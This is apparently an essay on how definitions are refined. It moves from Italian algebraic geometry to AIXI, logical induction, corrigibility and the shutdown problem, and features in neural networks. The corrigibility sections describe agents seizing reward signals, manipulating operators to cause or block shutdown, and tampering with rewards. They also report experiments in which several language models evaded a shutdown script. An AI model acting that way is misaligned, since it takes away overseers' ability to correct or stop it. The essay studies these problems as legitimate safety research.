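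In modern terms, Enriques and Severi lacked a definition. The theorem is roughly that, under suitable conditions, every movement of a curve on a surface that looks possible to a first approximation belongs to a real movement. Geometers now describe a first approximation with a nonzero quantity ε whose square is zero. A movement can be possible to a first approximation without belonging to a real one. In the equation x² = 0, for example, x can move from 0 to ε because ε² = 0, but it cannot really move away from 0. An algebraic proof has to show why this never happens with the curves in the theorem. Alexander Grothendieck's theory of schemes made quantities like ε acceptable in the 1960s, and Mumford used it to clarify the theorem in 1966.

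De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, dispute the idea that the Italian geometers did not care about rigour. In 1889 Castelnuovo used an unproved principle to count solutions. He told his readers it was unproved, and wrote that science benefits when authors state what they assume and what they prove. Felix Klein justified the principle topologically in 1892, and Severi justified it algebraically in 1921. Enriques's last book also warns readers which parts are less secure. He distinguished checking each small step from understanding how a whole theory fits together, and thought teachers overvalued the checking. De Toffoli and Fontanari accept that the school published false statements, but say that these were a particular problem late in Severi's career.

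The work could therefore survive loose notions. Brigaglia's history of the school, *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools*, opens by defending pioneers who take things for granted, arguing that strict rigour would hold them back. The greater problem was that the Italians had no reliable way to settle disagreements. After Enriques and his student Fabio Conforto had both failed to prove a statement, Conforto said he could not see why it was true. Enriques pointed his walking stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that Conforto might as well claim not to see the dog.

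When a proof is refuted, mathematicians can usually find the step that failed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and people believed it for eleven years. When Percy Heawood pointed out a case that Kempe had missed, nobody objected. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran describes the norm behind this, that a proof should be detailed enough for any counterexample to the theorem to lead to the faulty step. Lakatos's method depends on this norm too, since nobody can learn from a refuted proof without finding where it fails.

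De Toffoli and Fontanari think the Italian school of algebraic geometry declined because only exceptionally gifted people could use its methods. This is probably only part of the reason, since Italy's racial laws also forced Enriques out of his university post in 1938. But it suggests how vague notions become hard to replace. Students learn them from a master who has the judgement to use them well, and if they lack that judgement themselves, they have no written definition to criticise.

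### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems within days, so follow-up work can accumulate much faster than it did on OAE1. But they can look for counterexamples just as quickly. AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis after it had stood for 27 years.

People may also become less protective of old definitions when proofs are easier to produce. A researcher who can have fifty theorems proved again under a better definition loses less by admitting that the old one was wrong. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal proof, should also help, because they show which proofs no longer work when someone changes a definition. Enriques and Severi argued for 28 years about whether a proof was complete, and a proof checker would almost certainly have shortened that dispute.

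But a proof checker cannot determine whether a definition matches the target notion. An AI prover would probably have exposed the missing tag in OAE1 quickly, because no method can meet the privacy condition as printed and also detect forgeries. The attack on cookies, however, contradicts no theorem about OAE1. A prover could have found the attack if someone had asked for it, but that person would first have had to realise that users expected protection against it. Similarly, a program can confirm that the hospital table is 3-anonymous, but recognising that the table fails patients requires some idea of what they want.

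In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Researchers have often improved definitions while struggling with a proof. Seidel, for example, found uniform convergence by asking why Cauchy's argument failed. If an AI system supplies a finished proof and nobody studies it, researchers lose that chance to improve the definition. They may also miss signs that the definition is wrong. A prover asked for a function that skips no values and has some other property might return a relative of sin(1/x). A mathematician would start to doubt the definition after reading that answer, but not after only checking that the proof is valid.

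Researchers could also ask AI systems to judge definitions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least that well as the model about one time in 25, so this result might be partly luck. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

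Choosing between proposals differs from choosing between definitions, but both require judging whether the work addresses the problem people care about. If AI systems remain much better at proving theorems than at making this judgement, work based on a poor definition could grow faster than criticism of it. The risk is greatest where no attack or experiment would reveal the fault.

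## Alignment theory's definitions of an ideal agent

Under the best-known mathematical definition, an ideal agent needs unlimited computing power, so no experiment can test the definition directly. Theorists have instead looked for its faults with proofs and thought experiments.

### Why start with unlimited computing power

Theorists call this approach unbounded analysis. They first ask what program would solve a problem on a computer of any size, and only then how to make it fast enough to use. They argue that people who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what the problem is.

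Alignment theorists' standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that somebody was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position leaves the player a choice. A century later Alan Turing and others worked out what machines can compute, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly. It would list every legal move and every reply to the end of every possible game, then work backwards from the results, assuming that each player always picks the best move. No real computer could finish that search, and it took 47 more years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But a faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he did not know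 what it should compute.

Defenders of the method admit that assuming unlimited computing power can remove the hard part of a problem. Suppose an agent wants to build a more capable successor and check that it has the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, which rules out the case where the successor is more capable. They recommend stating what went wrong and requiring the next attempt to avoid it, much as Lakatos turned a failed step of a proof into a condition of the theorem.

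Chess is a favourable example because its rules already defined winning, so Shannon only had to find a method. Alignment theorists also have to decide what counts as success.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is the closest thing the field has to Shannon's program. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents the whole agent in one line. In slightly condensed notation, its action at step k is

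a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- Each q is a program that describes a possible world. The last sum covers every program that would produce the percepts e_1 to e_m in response to the actions a_1 to a_m, when it runs on a fixed universal computer U.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. If only two programs fit the agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 13, their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.
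- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- The alternating maxima and sums work like Shannon's search, with the world in place of the opponent. The agent averages over what the world might do and picks the best action for itself.

AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises average reward over all computable worlds, weighted in this way, so almost by construction no agent earns a higher average.

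### Known faults

AIXI is not computable, and its usual definition makes it further from computable than it needs to be. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proposed that any ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. They argued that an ideal that fails this test is useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI fails it, partly because no such program can always determine whether two actions are exactly equally good. When the agent's lifetime has no limit, the usual formula also considers only futures in which it survives forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and calculating their value one step at a time.

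AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to someone playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but can't be physically affected by anything in the game. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world. Critics have suggested that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it cannot represent that its thinking depends on the machine.

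The third fault is that AIXI is missing from its own set of hypotheses:

1. Every world AIXI considers is a program.
2. A program for a world that contains AIXI would have to calculate what AIXI does next.
3. No program can do that, because AIXI is not computable.
4. So AIXI gives no weight to any hypothesis that correctly describes a world containing itself, or another AIXI. Evidence can't help, because updating only rescales the weights of hypotheses already on the list.

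This fault is hard to remove because any agent that can learn to predict all computable sequences must be uncomputable. Suppose a computable program P predicts the next bit of any sequence. Another program can run P and output the opposite of the bit to which P assigns the higher probability. This produces a computable sequence that P gets wrong at every step.

A less obvious fault is that AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of the universal computer U, which determines how long each program is. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 0.5 per step by staying in a room, and two programs fit its experience. In one, leaving gives a reward of 0 per step forever, and in the other it gives 1. If the first program is 5 bits shorter, it gets 32 times the weight. The expected reward for leaving is then 1/33, or about 0.03 per step, so AIXI stays in the room and never learns whether it was right. With a different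 U, the second program could be 5 bits shorter instead, and AIXI would leave at once.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of U, the universal Turing machine that defines AIXI's prior, can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does better in some of them without doing worse in another. A defender can reply that U represents prior knowledge, that every learner needs some, and that refusing a risky experiment is often sensible. This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up on a single best agent that assumes nothing.

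### What theorists got from it

AIXI let researchers argue precisely about how an agent could go wrong. Its formula includes the reward signal but nothing about what people meant to reward. Suppose AIXI is confident that obeying its operators earns 0.8 per step, and that seizing the device that sends the signal would take 10 steps without reward and then earn 1 per step. If n steps remain, obeying earns 0.8n and seizing the device earns n − 10, so AIXI seizes it whenever n is more than 50. The inventor of a vaguer design would probably answer this criticism by saying they meant something else, but AIXI's formula is too exact to reinterpret.

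Demski and Garrabrant also drew a list of problems from its faults. An agent that is part of its world needs an account of what choosing means, models small enough to fit inside it, a way to trust successors smarter than itself, and protection against parts of itself that pursue their own goals. They illustrate the problem of choosing with an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and can reason about its own program. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

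1. If S has a proof, a long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
2. S is then true. The agent gets $5, and the part about the $10 counts as true because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, anything with this property is provable.
4. So S is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

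AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. The problem appears only when someone removes that assumption, so it would have been hard to find without a definition that made the assumption explicit.

Some of the accepted criticisms turned out to lack proofs. The obvious way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence, and researchers generally assumed that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that it can fail. In a world where each percept copies the last action, some sequence of actions prevents the predictor from ever becoming reliably confident that the percepts are copies. But an adversary picked that sequence, and the agent might never produce it. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 lets the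 predictor learn any deterministic world. Whether predicting actions and percepts together works for an agent that chooses its own actions is still open.

A more elaborate repair solved a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in game theory in 1993. They asked for a large set of strategies that contains every player's best strategy when the players believe that their opponents' strategies come from the same set. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing strategies one by one may never finish. Adding a player's missing best strategy changes what the opponent believes, which may change the opponent's best strategy to one that is also missing.

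Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano resolved this circularity in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50 per cent, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50 per cent and the random answer is allowed.

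A 2016 conference paper used these oracles to build a suitable set of strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not quite stated or proved a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. Their set includes all computable strategies and is limit computable. The corresponding version of AIXI can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself, and it is easier to approximate than the original AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how this version would treat improvements to itself, because it still needs unlimited computing power.

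Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is for worlds that an agent cannot model fully. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world, such as "every second bit is 0", and stands for the whole set of probability distributions that fit the description. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case:

max over actions a of (min over distributions P in the set of the expected reward from a under P).

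If a bet pays 10 on heads and the agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, the bet's expected value is 3 in the worst case, so the agent would rather have a guaranteed 4. A partial hypothesis can be true even when every complete hypothesis the agent could hold is false, as is usually the case for an agent smaller than its world. The theory is young, and Kosoy (2024) wrote in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which covers repeated choices among uncertain options, that the work had "only scratched the surface". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with standard ones, but it measures worst-case performance, which these agents are designed to do well on.

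### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner should give probability 1 to every theorem, including those nobody has proved. A real reasoner may know every instruction in a program and still be unsure what the program will output. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners with this kind of uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe it as one of several alternative frameworks partly motivated by AIXI's limitations.

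"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Every day the reasoner sets prices, traders buy and sell at those prices, and a slow but reliable process proves a few more sentences. A trader is a polynomial-time program whose trades depend continuously on the prices. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit, considering every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far allow. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

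Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents and its negation 40. A trader who buys both pays 90 cents for shares that will certainly be worth $1 together. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually close them. Or suppose the inductor prices "the nth digit of π is 7" at 30 cents for every large n. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares earns an average of 20 cents on each. The trader can cap its losses by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making more. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better.

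Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one trader, then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with the prices. They also proved that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit and that it develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. It also learns any pattern an efficient program can describe, often long before it could check the individual cases.

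The criterion closely resembles Ville's use of martingales, and Ville also combined many budgeted strategies into one. He used betting to test a sequence of outcomes against given probabilities, while the criterion uses it to test probabilities against given outcomes. But the paper's abstract compares the criterion to the "no Dutch book" arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in which irrational beliefs let a bookmaker guarantee himself a profit, and does not mention Ville or martingales. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that logical induction depended on von Mises's failed definition.

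*Logical Induction* presents its algorithm as a theoretical model, far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, so a logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million days, just as an encryption method can be asymptotically secure and useless with short keys. The criterion also doesn't tell an agent how to act. Bets help correct beliefs about sentences that are eventually proved or disproved, but they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had taken the other banknote.

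### Expected utility as the default

Most of these repairs still have the agent maximise a numerical score, as AIXI does. Economists justify this with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as though it maximised the average of some utility function. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often add that an agent without a utility function can be led through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off.

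John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) challenges the claim that an agent must have a utility function to avoid sure losses. Its example is a market, which may have no utility function of its own and still never accept a sure loss. A committee of two can do the same if it makes a change only when neither member ends up worse off.

| Option | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
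| A, slightly spoiled | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The committee refuses to swap A for B or B for A, so a utility function would have to assign them equal utility. The same is true of B and the spoiled version of A. Both versions of A would then have equal utility, but the committee would gladly swap the spoiled one for the unspoiled one, so it has no utility function. Nobody can exploit it, though, because every swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

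Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that the dominant approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. In their view, some values cannot be compared on one scale, rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those norms.

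Wentworth himself gave one of the best replies, with David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The members of such a committee can gain by making a deal in advance. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 2 now, and a coin toss will decide whether the committee is offered an option worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Ben, or the reverse. If each has a veto, they refuse both offers and stay at 2. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 3, and the committee acts as though it maximised the sum of their values. This pushes the committee towards a single utility function, though less strongly if members can't foresee the offers or the loser can back out.

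Another defence is to let a utility function depend on the whole history of the world, so that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks histories in which it twitches highest. This protects the definition from counterexamples, much as Baltzer protected Euler's formula by reserving the word "polyhedron" for solids that obey it. But because the definition then fits every agent, it cannot support a warning about capable ones in particular. To predict that an AI system will seek power, one has to say what its utility depends on and give evidence for that claim.

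AIXI shows little sign of lock-in. Hutter called the measure of intelligence based on it "objective" in 2012, but in 2015 he and Leike published a proof that the measure is entirely subjective. Most researchers in agent foundations went on to build other frameworks, and some of AIXI's supporters complain that they left too early. Expected utility is harder to judge. Meulemans and colleagues changed what an agent believes about itself and how it reasons about its choices, but their agents still maximise expected reward. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the reward but replaces the average with a worst case. Expected utility may have persisted because this part of the definition is right, or because theorists inherited it from economics and rarely needed to question it. If this is lock-in, it is mostly habit, since critics can publish and theorists who change their minds have no software to replace.

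### What would count as failure

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, call AIXI the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. They admit that it has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that turning it into practical algorithms remains difficult. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text approximates AIXI's method of prediction, which might explain why such training works so well, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a variant that predicts its own future reward directly instead of modelling the world.

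AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, a problem that Genewein and colleagues say Meulemans and colleagues have addressed. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. Such an agent can recognise that an opponent is its copy and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is the standard game-theoretic solution. But the agents still consider every computable universe, so they lack one of the features Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory to cover, which is being smaller than their world.

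Leike and Hutter showed that Pareto optimality fails as a standard for agents by proving that every policy meets it. It is much harder to show that a definition fails to describe real AI systems. Suppose a theorem says that agents meeting some definition cooperate with their copies in a prisoner's dilemma. If two copies of a trained model betrayed each other, a theorist could answer that the model, like every real model, does not meet the theorem's conditions. If they cooperated, they might have learned to do so from human writing about the puzzle, so their cooperation would not show that the definition describes them.

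Theorems that hold for limited agents and limited times would give critics more to examine, as concrete security did in cryptography. Infra-Bayesian theorists have begun to prove some, for example in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and in Kosoy's paper on repeated choices. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. For one kind of problem, Kosoy's general theorem limits regret over N steps to roughly D²√N, where D measures the size of the problem. Earlier work had achieved roughly D√N, so with D = 100 the general guarantee is about a hundred times weaker than the earlier one. No comparable figure exists for how far a real AI system falls short of AIXI.

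## Definitions of corrigibility and of features inside neural networks

Nobody can build AIXI, but alignment researchers have also tried to define things they hope to create or find in real AI systems. One is corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Another is a "feature", roughly a unit of meaning in the activity of a neural network. Researchers studied corrigibility mainly by proof for about ten years, while people looking for features could test their working definition on real models from the start.

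### The 2015 requirements

An agent that maximises almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent without this motive. They called an agent corrigible if it at least

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
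2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues did not know how to turn the whole list into mathematics, so they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if somebody presses the button, and should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. The researchers wanted a simple case from which to learn about corrigibility in general, and did not expect anyone to fit real systems with such a button.

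The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" rejects simply penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. The agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and would search for ways the penalty did not cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of trouble. A very capable system could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its motive to do so by making it indifferent to whether it was destroyed.

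Soares, Armstrong and colleagues worked this out for the shutdown button. They gave the agent a normal utility function, U_N, which applies if nobody presses the button, and another, U_S, which applies if somebody does and rewards shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 from U_N and 4 from U_S, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. It expects 7 on average, so it would give up almost 3 units of U_N to block the button. If shutdown were worth 15, it would instead try to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

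The remedy is to add a correction f to the agent's utility when somebody presses the button. For each action a that the agent can take beforehand,

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a].

Here the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 with or without a press. It will not give up anything to prevent or cause a press. It still shuts down after a press, because the extra 6 is the same whatever it does next.

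But an agent with no incentive to change the probability of a press also has no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagined such an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button reduces utility under the normal goal by 0.01, and that failing to stop them after a press is a disaster with a utility of −1,000 under U_S.

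| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown goal, if somebody presses | 4 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 5.99 | 1,010 |
| Corrected value, if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent lets the machines ignore the button. However bad the disaster is, the correction grows to compensate for it.

The agent may also shut itself down to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to its normal goal if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal goal is worth 10 whenever there is no press, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, so it builds it, even though pressing the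 button can't change how the coin landed.

Soares and colleagues reported both faults in the paper that analysed the proposal. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical actions might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the machines looked harder, because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They also doubted whether their requirements were clear. An agent that should preserve its shutdown behaviour but "otherwise" pursue its goal needs to know how much effort to spend on preserving that behaviour. Even "shut down" is vague for an agent that is constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

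### Shorter lists and different agents

Later researchers have mostly kept the 2015 conditions and looked for a different kind of agent, or settled for weaker requirements. A theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) leaves the conditions unchanged but gives a reason to stop trying to meet them by adjusting a single utility function. It shows that no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent satisfy all five conditions for the shutdown button across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. If that highest reward is 1, tampering gives a reward of more than 2 at every later step, while shutdown gives 0 forever.

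Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any improvement to the long one makes it prefer to survive. Utility indifference keeps the agent indifferent by recalculating the correction for every action. Thornley instead drops completeness, which Wentworth's committee of Ann and Ben also violates.

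His agents have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, a condition he calls POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can do one of two things:

- allow shutdown, making 1 paperclip now and having a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 2 more;
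- resist, making none now but having a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make 2.

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A POST agent only compares lives of equal length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life, and 3 instead of 2 in a long one. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent does not resist, given some further conditions that Thornley thinks competent agents will meet.

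Thornley lists exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the button. If the agent resists and survives, it might also take that as evidence that it is powerful and can therefore make 10 more paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then better if its life is long, so the argument no longer applies. As in the coin example, an action changes what the agent can infer from whether it gets shut down. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare and that the agent would put few resources into resisting.

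POST replaces the 2015 definition instead of repairing it. Thornley asks only that an agent shut down on command, leave the shutdown button alone and otherwise be competent. A POST agent won't use resources to change how long it is likely to run, so it won't use them to repair a broken button unless its other goals favour doing so. Utility indifference also failed to make agents repair the button, which was a fault under the 2015 definition but isn't under Thornley's shorter list. Thornley argues that the easiest way for agents to build other agents is to copy themselves, and that the copies would also allow shutdown.

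*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) replaces the definition more completely by giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. A system that escaped human control would then switch itself off. This proposal drops the condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had included that condition because an agent that sought shutdown might threaten or manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein considers that danger less serious than they did.

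Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops that condition, and limits the problem to systems whose actions would cause an existential catastrophe. These systems should shut down when asked and should not prevent anyone from asking. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people would learn from an urgent request that continuing might be disastrous. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on this kind of learning. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, they pointed out, might learn from people which drugs satisfy them most and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Thorstad's answer depends on the agent caring enough about what people want, and he thinks his opponents have not shown that this is unlikely.

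### Testing shutdown on real models

Thornley's definition is easier to test than the 2015 list because it specifies which choices an agent should make at random. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (updated October 2026) describes training four language models to satisfy it. During training, a model got less reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. The neutrality score is 1 if a model chooses equally often between two shutdown times and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, while the untrained models scored at most 0.23.

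The models also faced a kind of problem they had not trained on. In one example, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its legal summary would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The model can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the work lowers both scores by 2. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should refuse. Answers that accepted lower scores to change the chance of early shutdown were 5 to 20 percentage points less common after the new training than after ordinary fine-tuning, which is a real effect but far from a guarantee. The order of the options had partly caused some earlier results, so the experiments were rerun with the order randomised.

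Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when more time would help. In one training task, a model can shut down early with an analysis scoring 5 or late with one scoring 9. A neutral model chooses each half the time and averages 7, when it could always get 9. The experimenters still give it full marks for usefulness, because they compare each answer only with the best possible answer for the same shutdown time. Their test therefore relies on a second provisional definition, since they know this measure does not match the ordinary meaning of "useful". They chose it because rewarding the average score would teach models to prefer later shutdown.

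Thornley's theory weakens this objection in practice, where an agent usually cannot choose when it is shut down and does not have to choose at random. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. With the weights in Thornley's example, it adds up the results for each possible lifetime. That gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing, so it invests. But it ignores how likely each lifetime is, so it would invest even if shutdown before the payoff were 99 per cent likely, which users might not want.

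Other experiments measure shutdown behaviour without using any of these theories. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) did so between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from confusion about conflicting instructions rather than a wish to keep running, since the experimenters' definition covers behaviour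 from either cause.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks. Researchers can keep adding new recordings, so models are less likely to have seen the test during training.

### Manipulation

Both Thornley and Thorstad leave out the requirement that an agent must not manipulate people. Thornley explains that whether an agent has resisted shutdown can depend on what people want, since it may avoid shutdown by satisfying the user but not by manipulating her. A POST agent has little reason to do either to extend its life, so its designers conveniently do not have to define the difference. It might still manipulate people to get more paperclips within a life of a given length.

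Steven Byrnes's doubts about a True Name for corrigibility are mostly about this requirement. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he reviews several attempts to repair the original notion by defining manipulation. Max Harms suggested in 2024 penalising any difference between what people want and what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing. He admitted that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy, and that he knew of no better formula.

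Manipulation could also be defined as pushing someone away from what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but has no idea how to train a system to want to meet this standard. Abram Demski suggests defining an agent as something for which an observer can predict what it will achieve more easily than how it will do so. By that definition, a person whom an AI system has brainwashed into wanting paperclips is still an agent if her plans for making them are clever enough. Penalising large effects doesn't help either, because good advice can change a life as much as manipulation can.

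Byrnes also considers letting AI systems use human judgements to learn which conversations are good. He regards this as giving up on a True Name, and worries that a system could slowly change the judgements it learns from. The candidate definitions he reviews fail in different ways, which suggests that adding a single condition would not solve the problem, though his review does not prove that a definition is impossible.

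### What counts as a feature

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers want to know what the numbers mean, but a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features, which may be spread over many neurons.

Interpretability researchers have never settled on a definition of a feature. One definition counts any property of a text that people recognise, such as being in French, but this leaves out properties that a network uses and people have no word for. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which is hard to check in a network that is too small. A causal definition requires that changing a feature alter the network's output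 in a specific way. These definitions can pick out different features. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that "the letter L" is one concept to a person, but a network might represent capital and lower-case L separately.
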